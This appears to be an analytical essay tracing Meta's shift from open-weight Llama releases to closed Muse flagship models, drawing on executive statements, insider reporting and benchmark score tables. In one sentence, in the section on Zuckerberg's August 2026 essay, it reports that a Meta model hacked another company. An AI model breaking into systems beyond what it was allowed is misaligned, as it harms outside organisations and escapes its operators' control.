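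After the letter appeared, reporters asked Meta whether it might keep its most advanced models closed. Dataconomy reported that a spokesperson said Meta's position on open source was "unchanged". Meta planned to keep releasing leading open models and also expected to train closed ones.

### A reversal or an old reservation

Several commentators thought Meta's position had changed considerably. Nolan saw signs of a retreat. A columnist in Advisor Perspectives (2025) called it a "critical pivot" and argued that the day's announcements had helped Meta get through what might have looked like an embarrassing admission that its first strategy was failing. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* recalled that Zuckerberg had once cursed about closed platforms and suggested he was playing down a possible shift on the earnings call.

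On the other reading, Zuckerberg was preparing to use a condition he had stated in April 2024, when he said that Meta would not necessarily open everything and that a qualitative change in capability could make release irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. If he was right, that was the kind of qualitative change he had described.

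The condition was old, but Zuckerberg now gave it more weight. In April 2024 he was optimistic that Meta would be able to open its models for the foreseeable future, and he treated closure as an exception he hoped to avoid. By July 2025 he was describing openness as a choice Meta would have to make repeatedly. The concern about helping competitors is unrelated to danger and belongs with his commercial condition, that release should help Meta.

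So the spokesperson could truthfully say that Meta had never promised to open everything. But Zuckerberg now expected to withhold more, and he had abandoned or at least weakened one of his arguments for release. Developers who had chosen Llama because of the 2024 letter could reasonably call this a reversal, because he had asked them to treat Llama as a long-term standard and had not repeated the condition from the podcast.

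### "The Future is for Everyone"

Zuckerberg argued publicly for openness again in the summer of 2026. He made the case in The Wall Street Journal on 28 July, in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026), and on 10 August he published a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. The timing was uncomfortable because a Meta model had hacked another company only days earlier, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

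Zuckerberg's main argument is about the balance of power, a phrase PPC Land counted 23 times in the essay. He argues that no AI can serve everyone's values at once, because people want different and sometimes opposing things. A single superintelligence would have to favour some people over others, even if its makers meant well. He concludes that safety has to come from many people and institutions having capable AI and keeping one another in check.

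He gives the example of a superintelligent lawyer. Someone who alone had such a lawyer could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation. He makes the same argument about computer security. One person with superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, but if everyone had them, defenders could find and fix the holes. This assumes that defenders gain at least as much as attackers.

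Even if the argument is sound, it mostly supports wide access to AI, which people can have without the weights. A closed assistant with a free version would also give everyone a lawyer, and much of the essay describes such an assistant, run by Meta. Open weights would add a check on Meta itself, since a company that controls an assistant can withdraw it or change the advice it gives. Zuckerberg responds to this worry by promising a private mode that Meta could not see into, and assistants that pursue their users' goals rather than the company's. These are promises about Meta's conduct, whereas people who have downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Meta does.

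Zuckerberg also criticised other developers, writing that "the most dangerous scenario" for keeping control over AI would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) presented the essay as a challenge to the vision of OpenAI and Anthropic. But a lab that sells access to a closed model is not keeping it entirely for itself, so the criticism does not cover those companies' usual practice, or Meta's own practice with Muse Spark. In 2024 his complaint was broader: companies with closed models would control what others could build. By August 2026 Meta was one of those companies.

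He had also come to value a short lead much more highly. Innovations spread within months, he wrote, but people always want the most advanced model, so even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". He was arguing against rules that would slow American labs and did not apply the point to Meta's weights, but publishing a leading model would also shorten Meta's lead by helping rivals catch up sooner. In 2024 he had cited the same fierce competition to argue that a company gave away little by opening a model.

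The essay also makes a newer argument for openness, based on national rivalry. Zuckerberg expects much of the world to use open models and wants them to come from the United States and its allies. He opposes restricting foreign open models and would rather help American developers compete by loosening the limits on their training data and protecting distillation. Meta would benefit from both changes. This argument does not require anyone to open a frontier model, because an American open model has to be better than the Chinese ones but can still be weaker than the best closed models, including Meta's own.

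On biological weapons, Zuckerberg was less cautious than he had been with Patel. He noted that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this had rarely become a serious problem. He wrote that labs should keep reducing the risk in their models, and that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples began to emerge. The 2024 condition was stricter because it would have stopped a release once Meta saw a dangerous capability, before anyone had used it. A change of strategy after the first harmful examples would come too late for the open-weight model that had made them possible. But he was discussing society's policy in general, and Meta still had safety criteria for its own releases.

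Near the end, he promised that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon", now that Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds its models, was up and running. By saying "resume", he acknowledged a pause, which he seems to attribute to the time needed to set up the new group. Wang had given biological risk as the reason for keeping Muse Spark closed. Both reasons could be true, since a new group may not have had time to make a risky model safe enough to release. But if setting up the group was the main cause, none of the four explanations accounts for the pause.

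Meta opened Muse Glimmer on the day of the essay, but news organisations disagreed about its plans for the larger Muse Spark. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta planned to open Muse Spark 1.2 itself, which it called Meta's most advanced model on the market. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) said that Muse Spark would remain closed.

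If Fortune was right, Meta was about to open its best available model, which would have contradicted the claim that it opens only weaker ones. But Meta did not release Muse Spark Open until 15 October, nine weeks after the essay. Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) noted that Meta had launched the closed Wonder models earlier the same week. By then, no version of Muse Spark was Meta's best model. Meta may have deliberately waited until it had a better model, or the open version may have taken longer than planned.

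The essay also included a plan to limit Zuckerberg's authority. He wrote that no one, including him, should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. Meta's independent directors would therefore approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them.

Under the arrangement Zuckerberg described, the directors could object to a dangerous release but could not make Meta open a safe model it preferred to sell, because their role covers only safety. Their independence is also limited, since Zuckerberg acknowledged in the same paragraph that Meta is controlled by its founder.

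### Statements since the launch of Muse Wonder

When Meta launched Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026, Zuckerberg posted that it "brings us to the frontier", according to NewsBricks' *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Models With Advanced Coding* (2026). In its third-quarter results nine days later, Meta (2026) quoted him as calling it "our first frontier model".

Zuckerberg's 2024 letter described the largest Llama 3.1 as the first "frontier-level" open model. In 2026, when he had Wonder to promote, he called it Meta's first frontier model. If it was, Llama never reached the frontier and Meta had opened only trailing models until then, which would support the trailing explanation. But his beliefs at the time matter more for understanding the decision to open Llama than how he ranked it two years later. In July 2024 he told developers that Llama competed with the best models and might soon surpass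 them, and he opened it anyway.

Meta sells access to Wonder to companies through an API and to consumers through subscriptions of up to $200 a month, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race*. So one of the four reasons in the 2024 letter, that release would not undercut Meta's revenue, no longer applies to its best model. Wonder has also become "more of the product itself", a possibility Zuckerberg had raised with Patel. The paid version of Muse, the personal assistant Meta launched in September, is to run on it.

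Zuckerberg expanded on these commercial plans in the third-quarter earnings call. He said Meta was not charging every user of the assistant from the start because it wanted to build a network of people and businesses, which would become more valuable as it grew. But Muse cost more to run than many of Meta's earlier products, so the company would start making money from it "somewhat sooner" than usual, Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026) reported. In 2024 he had hoped outside developers would form an ecosystem around Llama's weights, but he now wants a network of people who use Meta's own assistant, which can grow without Meta releasing the weights.

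Neither Global News nor TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip* reported that anyone on the call discussed opening Wonder. Wang's comment that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology is the closest thing to a stated policy, but it does not address what will happen when Wonder is no longer the most advanced. Wang told The Business Times that his group had already begun work on larger models. If Meta follows the pattern it set with Muse Spark, it will open some version of Wonder after a larger model replaces it.

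Zuckerberg said little at the launch to suggest that he thought Wonder was too dangerous to open. He rejected calls for the industry to slow down, telling the Financial Times that AI could be "engineered with normal guardrails" (quoted by Asianet Newsable). Safety may still have been a reason for keeping Wonder closed, since guardrails are easier to maintain on a closed model, but he would probably have sounded more worried if it were the main one.

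### What public statements can show about motive

Zuckerberg stated both the safety condition and the commercial condition in an April 2024 interview, so Meta's critics cannot say that he made them up after the company had decided to close its models. Still, a careful executive would want such conditions on record whatever he planned to do later. The interview shows that he had thought about both danger and revenue, but not which of them determined Meta's decision in 2026.

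Zuckerberg's emphasis also varied with his audience. He wrote the 2024 letter partly to persuade developers to build on Llama, and it gives many reasons to trust Meta. He raised the worry about helping competitors when an analyst asked about returns on investment. The August 2026 essay was for the public and governments. 404 Media described it as a defence against the backlash to AI and to Meta's own practices, and said that he occasionally writes such essays for the company's purposes. PPC Land observed that the essay never mentions advertising. In the second quarter of 2025, advertising brought in $46.6 billion of Meta's $47.5 billion revenue. Zuckerberg may be sincere in the essay, but it can't be a full account of the company's interests.

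Zuckerberg's admission that Meta will open a model only "as long as it's helping us" deserves weight because it is unflattering, and he had no obvious reason to say it to Patel's audience of technologists unless he believed it. His admission that Meta hesitates to help competitors is also unflattering, but it is weaker evidence because investors would have welcomed it. The statement that Meta withheld a model for public safety may be true, but it is weak evidence by itself because any company would be glad to say it.

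Zuckerberg could have sincerely believed every word of his 2024 letter and still decided to keep Wonder closed, because most of the letter's reasons for open release no longer applied by October 2026. Meta was by then selling access to its best model, and Zuckerberg thought even a two-month lead valuable. Meta also considered its own model as good as its competitors', so it did not need to open Wonder to stay independent of them. Only the hope of setting a standard still favoured release, and Muse Spark Open might serve that purpose well enough.

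That makes it harder to use the closure as proof that the letter was a pretence, and harder to tell which change mattered most. A frontier model that Meta did not sell would have helped show whether its openness depended on trailing the frontier or on revenue, but Meta announced that Wonder had reached the frontier and began charging for it at the same launch. Meta's public statements are not enough to separate the two causes, but what its executives told one another before the launch might be.

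## Reports from inside Meta on why the policy changed

Senior people at Meta were discussing a closed flagship almost nine months before the company released one. On 14 July 2025, *Meta's superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025) relayed a New York Times report that Alexandr Wang and a small group of colleagues had talked the week before about abandoning Behemoth, the largest version of Llama 4, and developing a closed model instead. Zuckerberg's letter about being careful with open source came out on 30 July. Over the following year, insiders gave reporters several reasons for the change. Most spoke anonymously. Wang and Yann LeCun spoke under their own names, but each had a reputation to protect.

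### From Behemoth to Avocado

Siegler, in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, quotes the Times report, which cited two people with knowledge of the matter. He adds that The Information backed up the report, and suggests that opponents of the change may have leaked the story to put pressure on Meta. If so, the sources could have known what Wang's group discussed, but they had a reason to make it sound alarming. TechCrunch's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* cautioned that the change was only under discussion and that Zuckerberg would have to approve it.

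According to the same Times report, Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because it performed poorly in internal tests. So Wang's group was considering both whether to drop a weak model and whether to make its successor closed. Behemoth's poor results are a good reason to drop it, but they don't explain why the next model should be closed.

Zuckerberg later scrapped Behemoth, a finished model that fell short of Meta's hopes, and Meta neither sold nor published it. This counts against the simplest form of the trailing explanation, that Meta publishes its models when it is behind. Meta may have been too far behind to gain from a release, and it may also have wanted to avoid a second embarrassment after Llama 4.

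Meta continued the Llama line at first. About a month after the new superintelligence group began work, its leading team, TBD Lab, was building another Llama model that some staff called Llama 4.5, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meet TBD Lab, Meta’s Superintelligence SWAT Team*. The newspaper relied on unnamed people and a memo from Wang, and did not report whether the model would be open. Insiders were apparently still debating whether to make it open when Zuckerberg split the group into four units. EMARKETER's *Meta splits AI division, cancels frontier model, and braces for departures* mentions the debate, citing Business Insider.

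On 9 December, CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) reported that a successor to Llama, code-named Avocado, could be proprietary, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. The next day, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025), also citing anonymous sources, reported that Avocado might be a closed model that Meta could sell access to. It described Zuckerberg as involved in the daily work and as turning the company towards a model that customers would pay to use. The Wall Street Journal reported on the schedule that month. According to ARY News' *Meta targets 2026 launch for new image and video AI models* (2025), Wang and Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, told staff that the company aimed to launch Avocado in the first half of 2026.

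Bloomberg's report is the most direct inside evidence that Meta changed its policy to earn revenue, but it describes Meta's plans five months after Wang's group first discussed a closed model. Meta may have wanted to sell access from the start, or it may have already preferred a closed model for other reasons and later found a commercial use for it.

On 6 April 2026, two days before Muse Spark came out, Axios reported that Meta was holding back the weights for commercial and safety reasons. Its unnamed sources said Meta wanted to keep some pieces of the new models proprietary and make sure that open versions did not add new levels of risk before releasing them. Wang had also indicated that some of the largest models would stay closed. Telecom Live's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* reported that the biological-risk warnings he later cited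 came "in the course of early training".

Axios had mentioned safety before the launch, so Wang did not simply think of it afterwards. But his group had discussed a closed model in July 2025, when it had no such model to test. The warnings during Muse Spark's training may have settled the decision about that model, but they cannot have prompted the first discussions. A more general worry about future models could have prompted them, although the sources who described those discussions to the Times are not on record as mentioning one.

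### The advocates of openness lose influence

LeCun has given the fullest on-the-record account of how Meta came to open Llama 2. At the VivaTech conference in 2026, he said Meta's leaders had debated the release every week, and that he and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had argued vehemently for it. Zuckerberg finally told them, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported these remarks.

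Joelle Pineau, who had also supported the release, left Meta in 2025, and LeCun announced in November that he would leave too. Bosworth stayed, but Meta asked him to cut $2 billion from Reality Labs, its glasses and headset division, to fund AI. Keegan and Molla's *Reports* cites a December 2025 New York Times article for this and notes that Meta said the budget was not final. The article also described a dispute over Wang's new model. Bosworth and Cox wanted Wang's team to train it on Instagram and Facebook data to improve Meta's feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google before focusing on products.

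The outcome of their argument affects how much Meta would lose by releasing a model's weights, although they were not arguing about weights. A model that improves Instagram's advertising makes its money through Instagram, so Meta can release it and lose little. If Meta wants the model to compete directly with OpenAI's and Google's, releasing it helps those companies more.

The people Zuckerberg hired in 2025 were also less attached to openness. CNBC reported in July, and again in December, that they questioned the open strategy and favoured building a more powerful proprietary model. Several came from companies with different habits, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Nat Friedman, who had run GitHub. Members of TBD Lab did not use Workplace, the internal social network where Meta's staff had traditionally shared their work.

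Meta became more guarded about research as well as weights. Huang and Weinberg reported in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* that a change affecting publication had annoyed members of FAIR, the research laboratory LeCun founded. LeCun said at VivaTech that talk of restricting publications was one of the reasons he left. Meta does not sell research papers, so lost sales are an unlikely reason to restrict them. A wish to stop helping competitors is a better explanation, and it would apply to weights too.

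Axios's sources described Wang more favourably, saying he believed that Meta could spread access to the latest AI and give developers an American open model. The two descriptions are compatible if he wanted to open some models and keep the strongest closed, which is what Meta later did. But the sources described his views in the week of his first major launch, when a promise of openness would have reassured developers.

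Zuckerberg had reasons for hiring Wang, so Wang's arrival does not fully explain the change. CNBC's sources said that the failure of Llama 4 in April 2025 was a significant catalyst for Zuckerberg's change of strategy and the reason Cox lost control of the AI division. LeCun described the same sequence to the Financial Times. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said that the team had "fudged a little bit" by using different versions of Llama 4 for different benchmarks, and that Zuckerberg was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

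LeCun is a good witness to the debate over Llama 2 because he took part in it, although he described it three years later. He is a weaker witness to Llama 4. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role*, he has said he was not involved in any of the models, apart from a very indirect role in the first Llama and his push to open the second. He also had grievances, as he thought Wang was inexperienced in research and believed the new hires were wrong to expect language models to lead to superintelligence. His account explains why Zuckerberg replaced the Llama team, but not why the new team had to keep its models closed.

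Zuckerberg made the final decision on Llama 2 in 2023 and still had the final say in 2025. The newcomers probably made a closed release easier to choose, since two of the strongest advocates of openness were gone by the time Muse Spark came out. But Zuckerberg had hired the newcomers to reach the frontier, so their influence on release policy was partly a result of that ambition. The change of leadership is therefore hard to treat as an independent cause.

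### Whether openness still paid

Another possibility is that Meta lost interest in openness because outside developers lost interest in Llama, which would support the ecosystem explanation. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, describes Llama 3 as Meta's most competitive model and says it gained momentum. Llama 4 did much worse, and CNBC wrote that it had failed to win over developers. The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the open approach lost support inside Meta after Llama 4's disappointing performance.

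On an earnings call in November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Gemini and Thinking Machines as model developers that used the company's chips. CNBC noticed that he never mentioned Llama, though he praised one of Meta's advertising models. The omission is only weak evidence that Llama had declined or failed to become a standard, because Huang was naming large customers rather than ranking open models. Siegler adds that Meta had apparently asked other companies to help pay for Llama and found none willing. Those companies could have valued Llama and still refused, because they could get it free.

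By then, Meta's engineers were training Avocado partly by distilling Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, according to Bloomberg reporting recounted by Keegan and Molla. Meta was learning from an open-weight ecosystem that did not centre on Llama. It could have done so without publishing anything itself, so the benefits of other companies' openness were a poor reason to continue its own.

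CNBC's sources gave no counts of downloads or of the models that outsiders build on each base, which would be a better test of whether developers had moved to DeepSeek and Qwen. The useful figures would predate July 2025, when Wang's group began discussing a move to closed models. A fall in Llama's share after that could result from Meta's policy change, since developers had good reason to avoid a base that might have no open successor. Even the earlier figures would not show how much Meta had gained from outsiders' work, because people can download a model and contribute nothing to it.

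Some people at Meta worried instead that the wrong outsiders were benefiting. CNBC reported that they were upset because R1, the model DeepSeek released in January 2025, incorporated pieces of Llama's architecture, the design of its calculations. Siegler raised the possibility that DeepSeek had distilled Llama, meaning that it trained its own model on Llama's outputs. DeepSeek wouldn't need Llama's weights for either, since it could copy an architecture from a published description and collect outputs through a paid interface. Closing the weights would therefore offer limited protection unless Meta also published less research and monitored how customers used its models.

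The anger about DeepSeek fits Zuckerberg's comment to investors in July 2025 that releasing a very large model might mainly help competitors. Insiders and Zuckerberg expressed the same concern separately, which makes it more credible. In terms of the inequality, Meta may have come to think that outsiders' improvements (I) were worth less than it had hoped, and that the lead it gave competitors (L) was worth more.

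A fall in what Meta gained from outsiders' work (I) would not have been enough to make it close its next model. Even if outsiders contributed nothing, Meta would lose nothing by publishing weights that it had no other use for. It would need a further reason to withhold them, such as sales, competition or danger. The ecosystem explanation can therefore account for Meta's declining enthusiasm about Llama, but not by itself for a closed Avocado.

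Meta's return to open weights in August 2026 is hard to explain if the success of Chinese laboratories had made openness pointless for Meta. By that summer, according to French Tech Journal, those laboratories dominated the open frontier, and the journalist Steven Levy told LeCun that people no longer looked to Meta to lead it. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) presented the return as a new attempt to revive a struggling strategy. Chinese success may even have made openness more attractive, because companies that wanted an American open model had few good options. Developers' shift to Chinese models could then have pushed Meta away from openness in 2025 and back towards it in 2026, depending on whether its executives thought they could win developers back.

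### Planning a closed model while falling behind

Meta was losing ground while it planned its closed model. CNBC reported in December 2025 that insiders and industry experts saw Meta's strategy as scattershot, which fed the perception that the company had fallen further behind. Google had just released Gemini 3, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5. On 2 April, The Next Web (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Avocado had fallen short of Google's models and others in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Meta's leaders were discussing whether to license Gemini temporarily for the company's own products but had not decided.

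Meta released Llama 3's weights when it was relatively competitive, and moved towards a closed flagship after Llama 4 had left it further behind. This is strong evidence against the version of the trailing explanation in which Meta's openness depended on its current rank. If being behind had been enough to keep Meta open, the failure of Llama 4 should have strengthened its commitment.

The version based on expected rank fares better, because Wang's whole task was to catch up. But Axios' sources said Meta knew its first new models might not compete across the board with the next ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. It hoped to lead with later models. Expected rank therefore does not by itself explain why Meta would withhold a model it expected to trail. Meta may have closed Muse Spark because releasing it openly would have revealed methods Meta wanted to keep for its successors, or because Meta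 wanted customers to get used to paying before it had a leading model to sell. Both reasons are plausible, but no insider is on record giving either.

The insiders were unreliable about dates. The Next Web repeated the claim that Meta had postponed Avocado to May or June, but six days later Meta released Muse Spark, which was presumably Avocado under its public name. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described Muse Spark as the first model since Zuckerberg overhauled the AI organisation. Meta's own statements were no more reliable. In December a spokesperson told CNBC that the timing of its model training had not meaningfully changed, although many people at the company had expected Avocado before the end of 2025.

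The reports that Meta might close its flagship model deserve more trust because they appeared months before Meta did so. The correct prediction is better evidence for the chronology than for any motive. An employee who knew that Avocado would probably be closed might have heard this from a colleague who cared about revenue or from one who was angry about DeepSeek, and Zuckerberg could have agreed with both.

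## What Meta released and how far it trailed the best models

From July 2023 to April 2025, Meta published the weights of every leading language model it released. Since April 2026, it has kept its leading models closed and published the weights of two weaker ones. Meta was still well behind its rivals when it made this change. If its rank explained the change, it would have trailed them in the first period and caught up by the start of the second.

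### Comparing scores across three years

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that people can compare models from different years. GPT-4 held the record with 126.2 when Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet held it with 130.0 when Meta released Llama 3.1 a year later. Neither Llama model is on Epoch's list of record holders, so both trailed the frontier, but the list doesn't show by how much.

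For Llama 4 and the Muse models, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is more useful. It is a weighted average of scores on tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models improve. For version 4.3, in September 2026, it introduced a newer programming test and replaced a test of banking tasks with one of business automation. For version 5, on 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two tests, upgraded three and dropped three others.

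A model's score can therefore fall sharply even if the model hasn't changed. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reports a score of 66 for Claude Fable 5.1 on 2 September, but The Free Press Journal reported only 53 in mid-October. Lambert gave Mistral Large 4, a French model, a score of 38 on 17 October, while Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model designs, recorded 26 for it on version 5. Changes in grading also affect scores. When Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a newer AI model for some of its checks in August, most scores shifted by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7.

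The gap between two models can also change. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon tied at 53 in mid-October, but two weeks later, on version 5, Astra scored 57 and Argon 50. So a difference of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better, even when both scores come from the same version.

The table compares each model with the best one available at about the same time. Each numerical gap uses scores from the same version of the index or from minor revisions of it.

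| Model | Released | Weights | Score | Best score at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Open | Below Epoch's record | 126.2 (GPT-4) | Behind, size unclear |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | Open | Below Epoch's record | 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Behind, probably slightly |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Open | 18, a year after release | – | Behind, size unclear |
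| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Closed | 43, on the July version | 51 or more (GPT-5.4 scored 51) | At least 8 |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | Open | 35 | 63 (Claude Opus 5) | 28 |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October 2026 | Closed | 52 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 6 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 12 October 2026 | Closed | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 2 |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Open | 39, Meta's figure | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 19 |
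| Muse Ember | 9 November 2026 | Closed | 36 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | About 29 |

### The open Llamas

Llama 2 easily fits the explanation that Meta's commitment to open weights depended on trailing the frontier. It was Meta's best model at the time, and it came out four months after GPT-4, which still held Epoch's record.

It is harder to tell how far Llama 3.1 405B trailed. The record had risen by less than 4 points since GPT-4, so a model only as good as the original GPT-4 would have been less than 4 points behind. That gap is within the uncertainty of a single score, since Epoch gives GPT-4 a range of about 121 to 130. Zuckerberg called Llama 3.1 405B "frontier-level" at the time. It probably trailed by a small margin, which soon grew when Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the record to 132.7 that September. Meta published the weights immediately, although this was its largest and best model.

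In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Llama 4 Maverick at 18 and the new Muse Spark at 52. Maverick was a year old by then, so the gap overstates how far behind it was at launch. But given Llama 4's poor reception, nobody seriously argues that it was at the frontier.

### Four closed versions of Muse Spark

In April 2026, Muse Spark scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. By July, after a change of version, its score was 43 and GPT-5.4's was 51, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). GPT-5.4 was already available when Muse Spark came out, so Meta trailed by at least 8 points when it first declined to publish a flagship's weights.

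Meta released three more versions by early September and kept each closed at launch. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 in July, when Claude Fable 5 led with 60. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57 in August, 6 points behind Claude Opus 5. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 on 2 September, or 62 with a longer-reasoning setting in limited preview, when Claude Fable 5.1 led with 66. The index changed slightly over the summer, but Meta was clearly catching up, and its policy for its best model did not change as it did so. Artificial Analysis headed its report on Muse Spark 1.3 "Meta reaches the frontier", six weeks before Zuckerberg said the same of Muse Wonder.

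The closed Spark models also fit poorly with a more careful version of the trailing explanation. In Habibi's economic model, a company closes a model only if it has a large enough lead over the best free one. Muse Spark 1.1 tied with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and Muse Spark 1.3 was one point ahead of GLM-5.3. On a test of realistic office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Muse Spark 1.2 below Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model.

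Meta could still find customers, partly because Muse Spark 1.3 cost less per task than GLM-5.3. It may also have been protecting methods it meant to use in stronger models. Neither reason requires Meta's model to be better than the ones people could download for free.

Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer in August. The model has 30 billion parameters, can run on a single powerful graphics card, and was never a contender for the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) put it 22 points below Muse Spark 1.2 and 3 points below Qwen3.6 27B, a slightly smaller Chinese model. Meta did not offer Glimmer through its own API at launch, so publishing the weights displaced no existing sales of that model.

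Lambert recalls that when Meta released Glimmer, Wang said the company was also preparing to open Muse Spark 1.2. That was Meta's best model at the time, but by its open release in October, Meta had replaced it with two better ones, first version 1.3 and then Wonder.

### The two decisions of October 2026

Meta launched Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) called them the company's most capable models. Wonder Full had no public API, so only subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's programming tool, could use it. Meta did not publish the weights of either model.

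The Free Press Journal reported that Artificial Analysis scored Wonder Full at 56 and the basic Wonder at 52. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, Claude Sonnet 5.5 tied with Wonder Full, and GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. Based on the traditional benchmarks, Lambert also put the Wonder models behind only Opus 5.5 and thought they were similar to Astra and Argon. According to The Indian Express, Wang told an interviewer that the Wonder models were "true frontier models" and competitive with the best available.

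Wonder Full's rank depends on the task. It scored 57.5 on SWE-Marathon, which tests work on long software projects, compared with 46.3 for Opus 5.5 and 42.5 for Astra. Both models beat it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming through the command line. Its overall rank may also have fallen in version 5 of Artificial Analysis's ranking, where Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. If Artificial Analysis had already scored Wonder Full on that version, it was at least 8 points behind the top model.

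On 15 October Meta released Muse Spark Open. Lambert agreed with the title of Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), and said no other American open-weight model came close. He ranked it near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, all three of them Chinese open-weight models.

Muse Spark Open is closely related to the closed Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3. Developers first train a base model, which takes most of the computing power, and then post-train it on more selective material to make it follow instructions, use software and refuse some requests. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by a team at Meta, said Muse Spark Open builds on the August release, has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, and received extra safety training to make misuse harder.

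Some observers thought Muse Spark Open was version 1.3 weakened by safety training, because it came out after 1.3 and scored lower. Lambert considered it much more likely that Meta had started from version 1.2 and that making it safer had lowered its score by about one point. The PyTorch title and Wang's August statement support his view.

Meta therefore gave away more than you would guess from the score. Muse Spark Open has the same foundation as Muse Spark 1.3 but lacks the extra post-training that produced that version. Anyone can download it, and Meta supplied tools for training it further. The Wonder models have larger and stronger base models, which outsiders can't obtain. In October, Meta opened one version of a model from its previous generation and kept its new generation closed.

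#### Whether the scores are comparable

The score of 39 for Muse Spark Open is plausible, but it is Meta's own figure. On the day of the release, Artificial Analysis still described Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with 26 points, as the leading American open-weight model, so it had evidently not yet counted Muse Spark Open. Two days later, Lambert compared the Muse models on the Artificial Analysis scale. His ranking is consistent with a score of 39 but is not an independent test of it.

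The scores of 56, 58 and 39 all date from the four weeks before version 5 came out. Raschka's records show version 4.3.2 in use as late as 24 October, so they probably belong to version 4.3 or a minor revision of it. The 17-point gap between Wonder Full and Muse Spark Open is far too large to be the result of such a revision.

Harder tests account for nearly all of the 18-point difference between the 39 and the 57 that Muse Spark 1.2 scored in August. If Lambert is right that safety training lowered the score by one point, Muse Spark 1.2 itself would have scored about 40 in October.

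#### What the pair can separate

Meta closed Wonder Full and opened Muse Spark Open within three days. Its executives, rank and expectations were the same on both dates, so they can't explain why it treated the two models differently. The reason must have had something to do with the models themselves.

Several differences between Wonder Full and Muse Spark Open could have mattered. Wonder Full was much more capable, and customers would pay more for it. It might also be more dangerous, and its weights would have been more useful to competitors. Muse Spark Open had better prospects as a free model than its rank suggests, since Lambert finds that developers adopt Western open-weight models far more readily than Chinese ones of similar size and performance. When Meta released it, the American company Reflection and the European company Mistral had announced scores for weaker models but had not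 yet released the weights. That timing fits the ecosystem explanation, because a company that wants developers to build on its model benefits from reaching them before its rivals.

### Testing the three readings

The table compares each of Meta's decisions with the three readings of the trailing explanation.

| Decision | Present rank | Expected rank | Particular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened Llama 2 | Fits | Unclear | Contradicts |
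| Opened Llama 3.1 405B | Contradicts if Meta had nearly caught up | Contradicts | Contradicts |
| Opened Llama 4 | Fits | Unclear | Contradicts |
| Closed Muse Spark | Contradicts | Fits | Fits |
| Opened Muse Glimmer, kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed | Contradicts | Fits | Fits |
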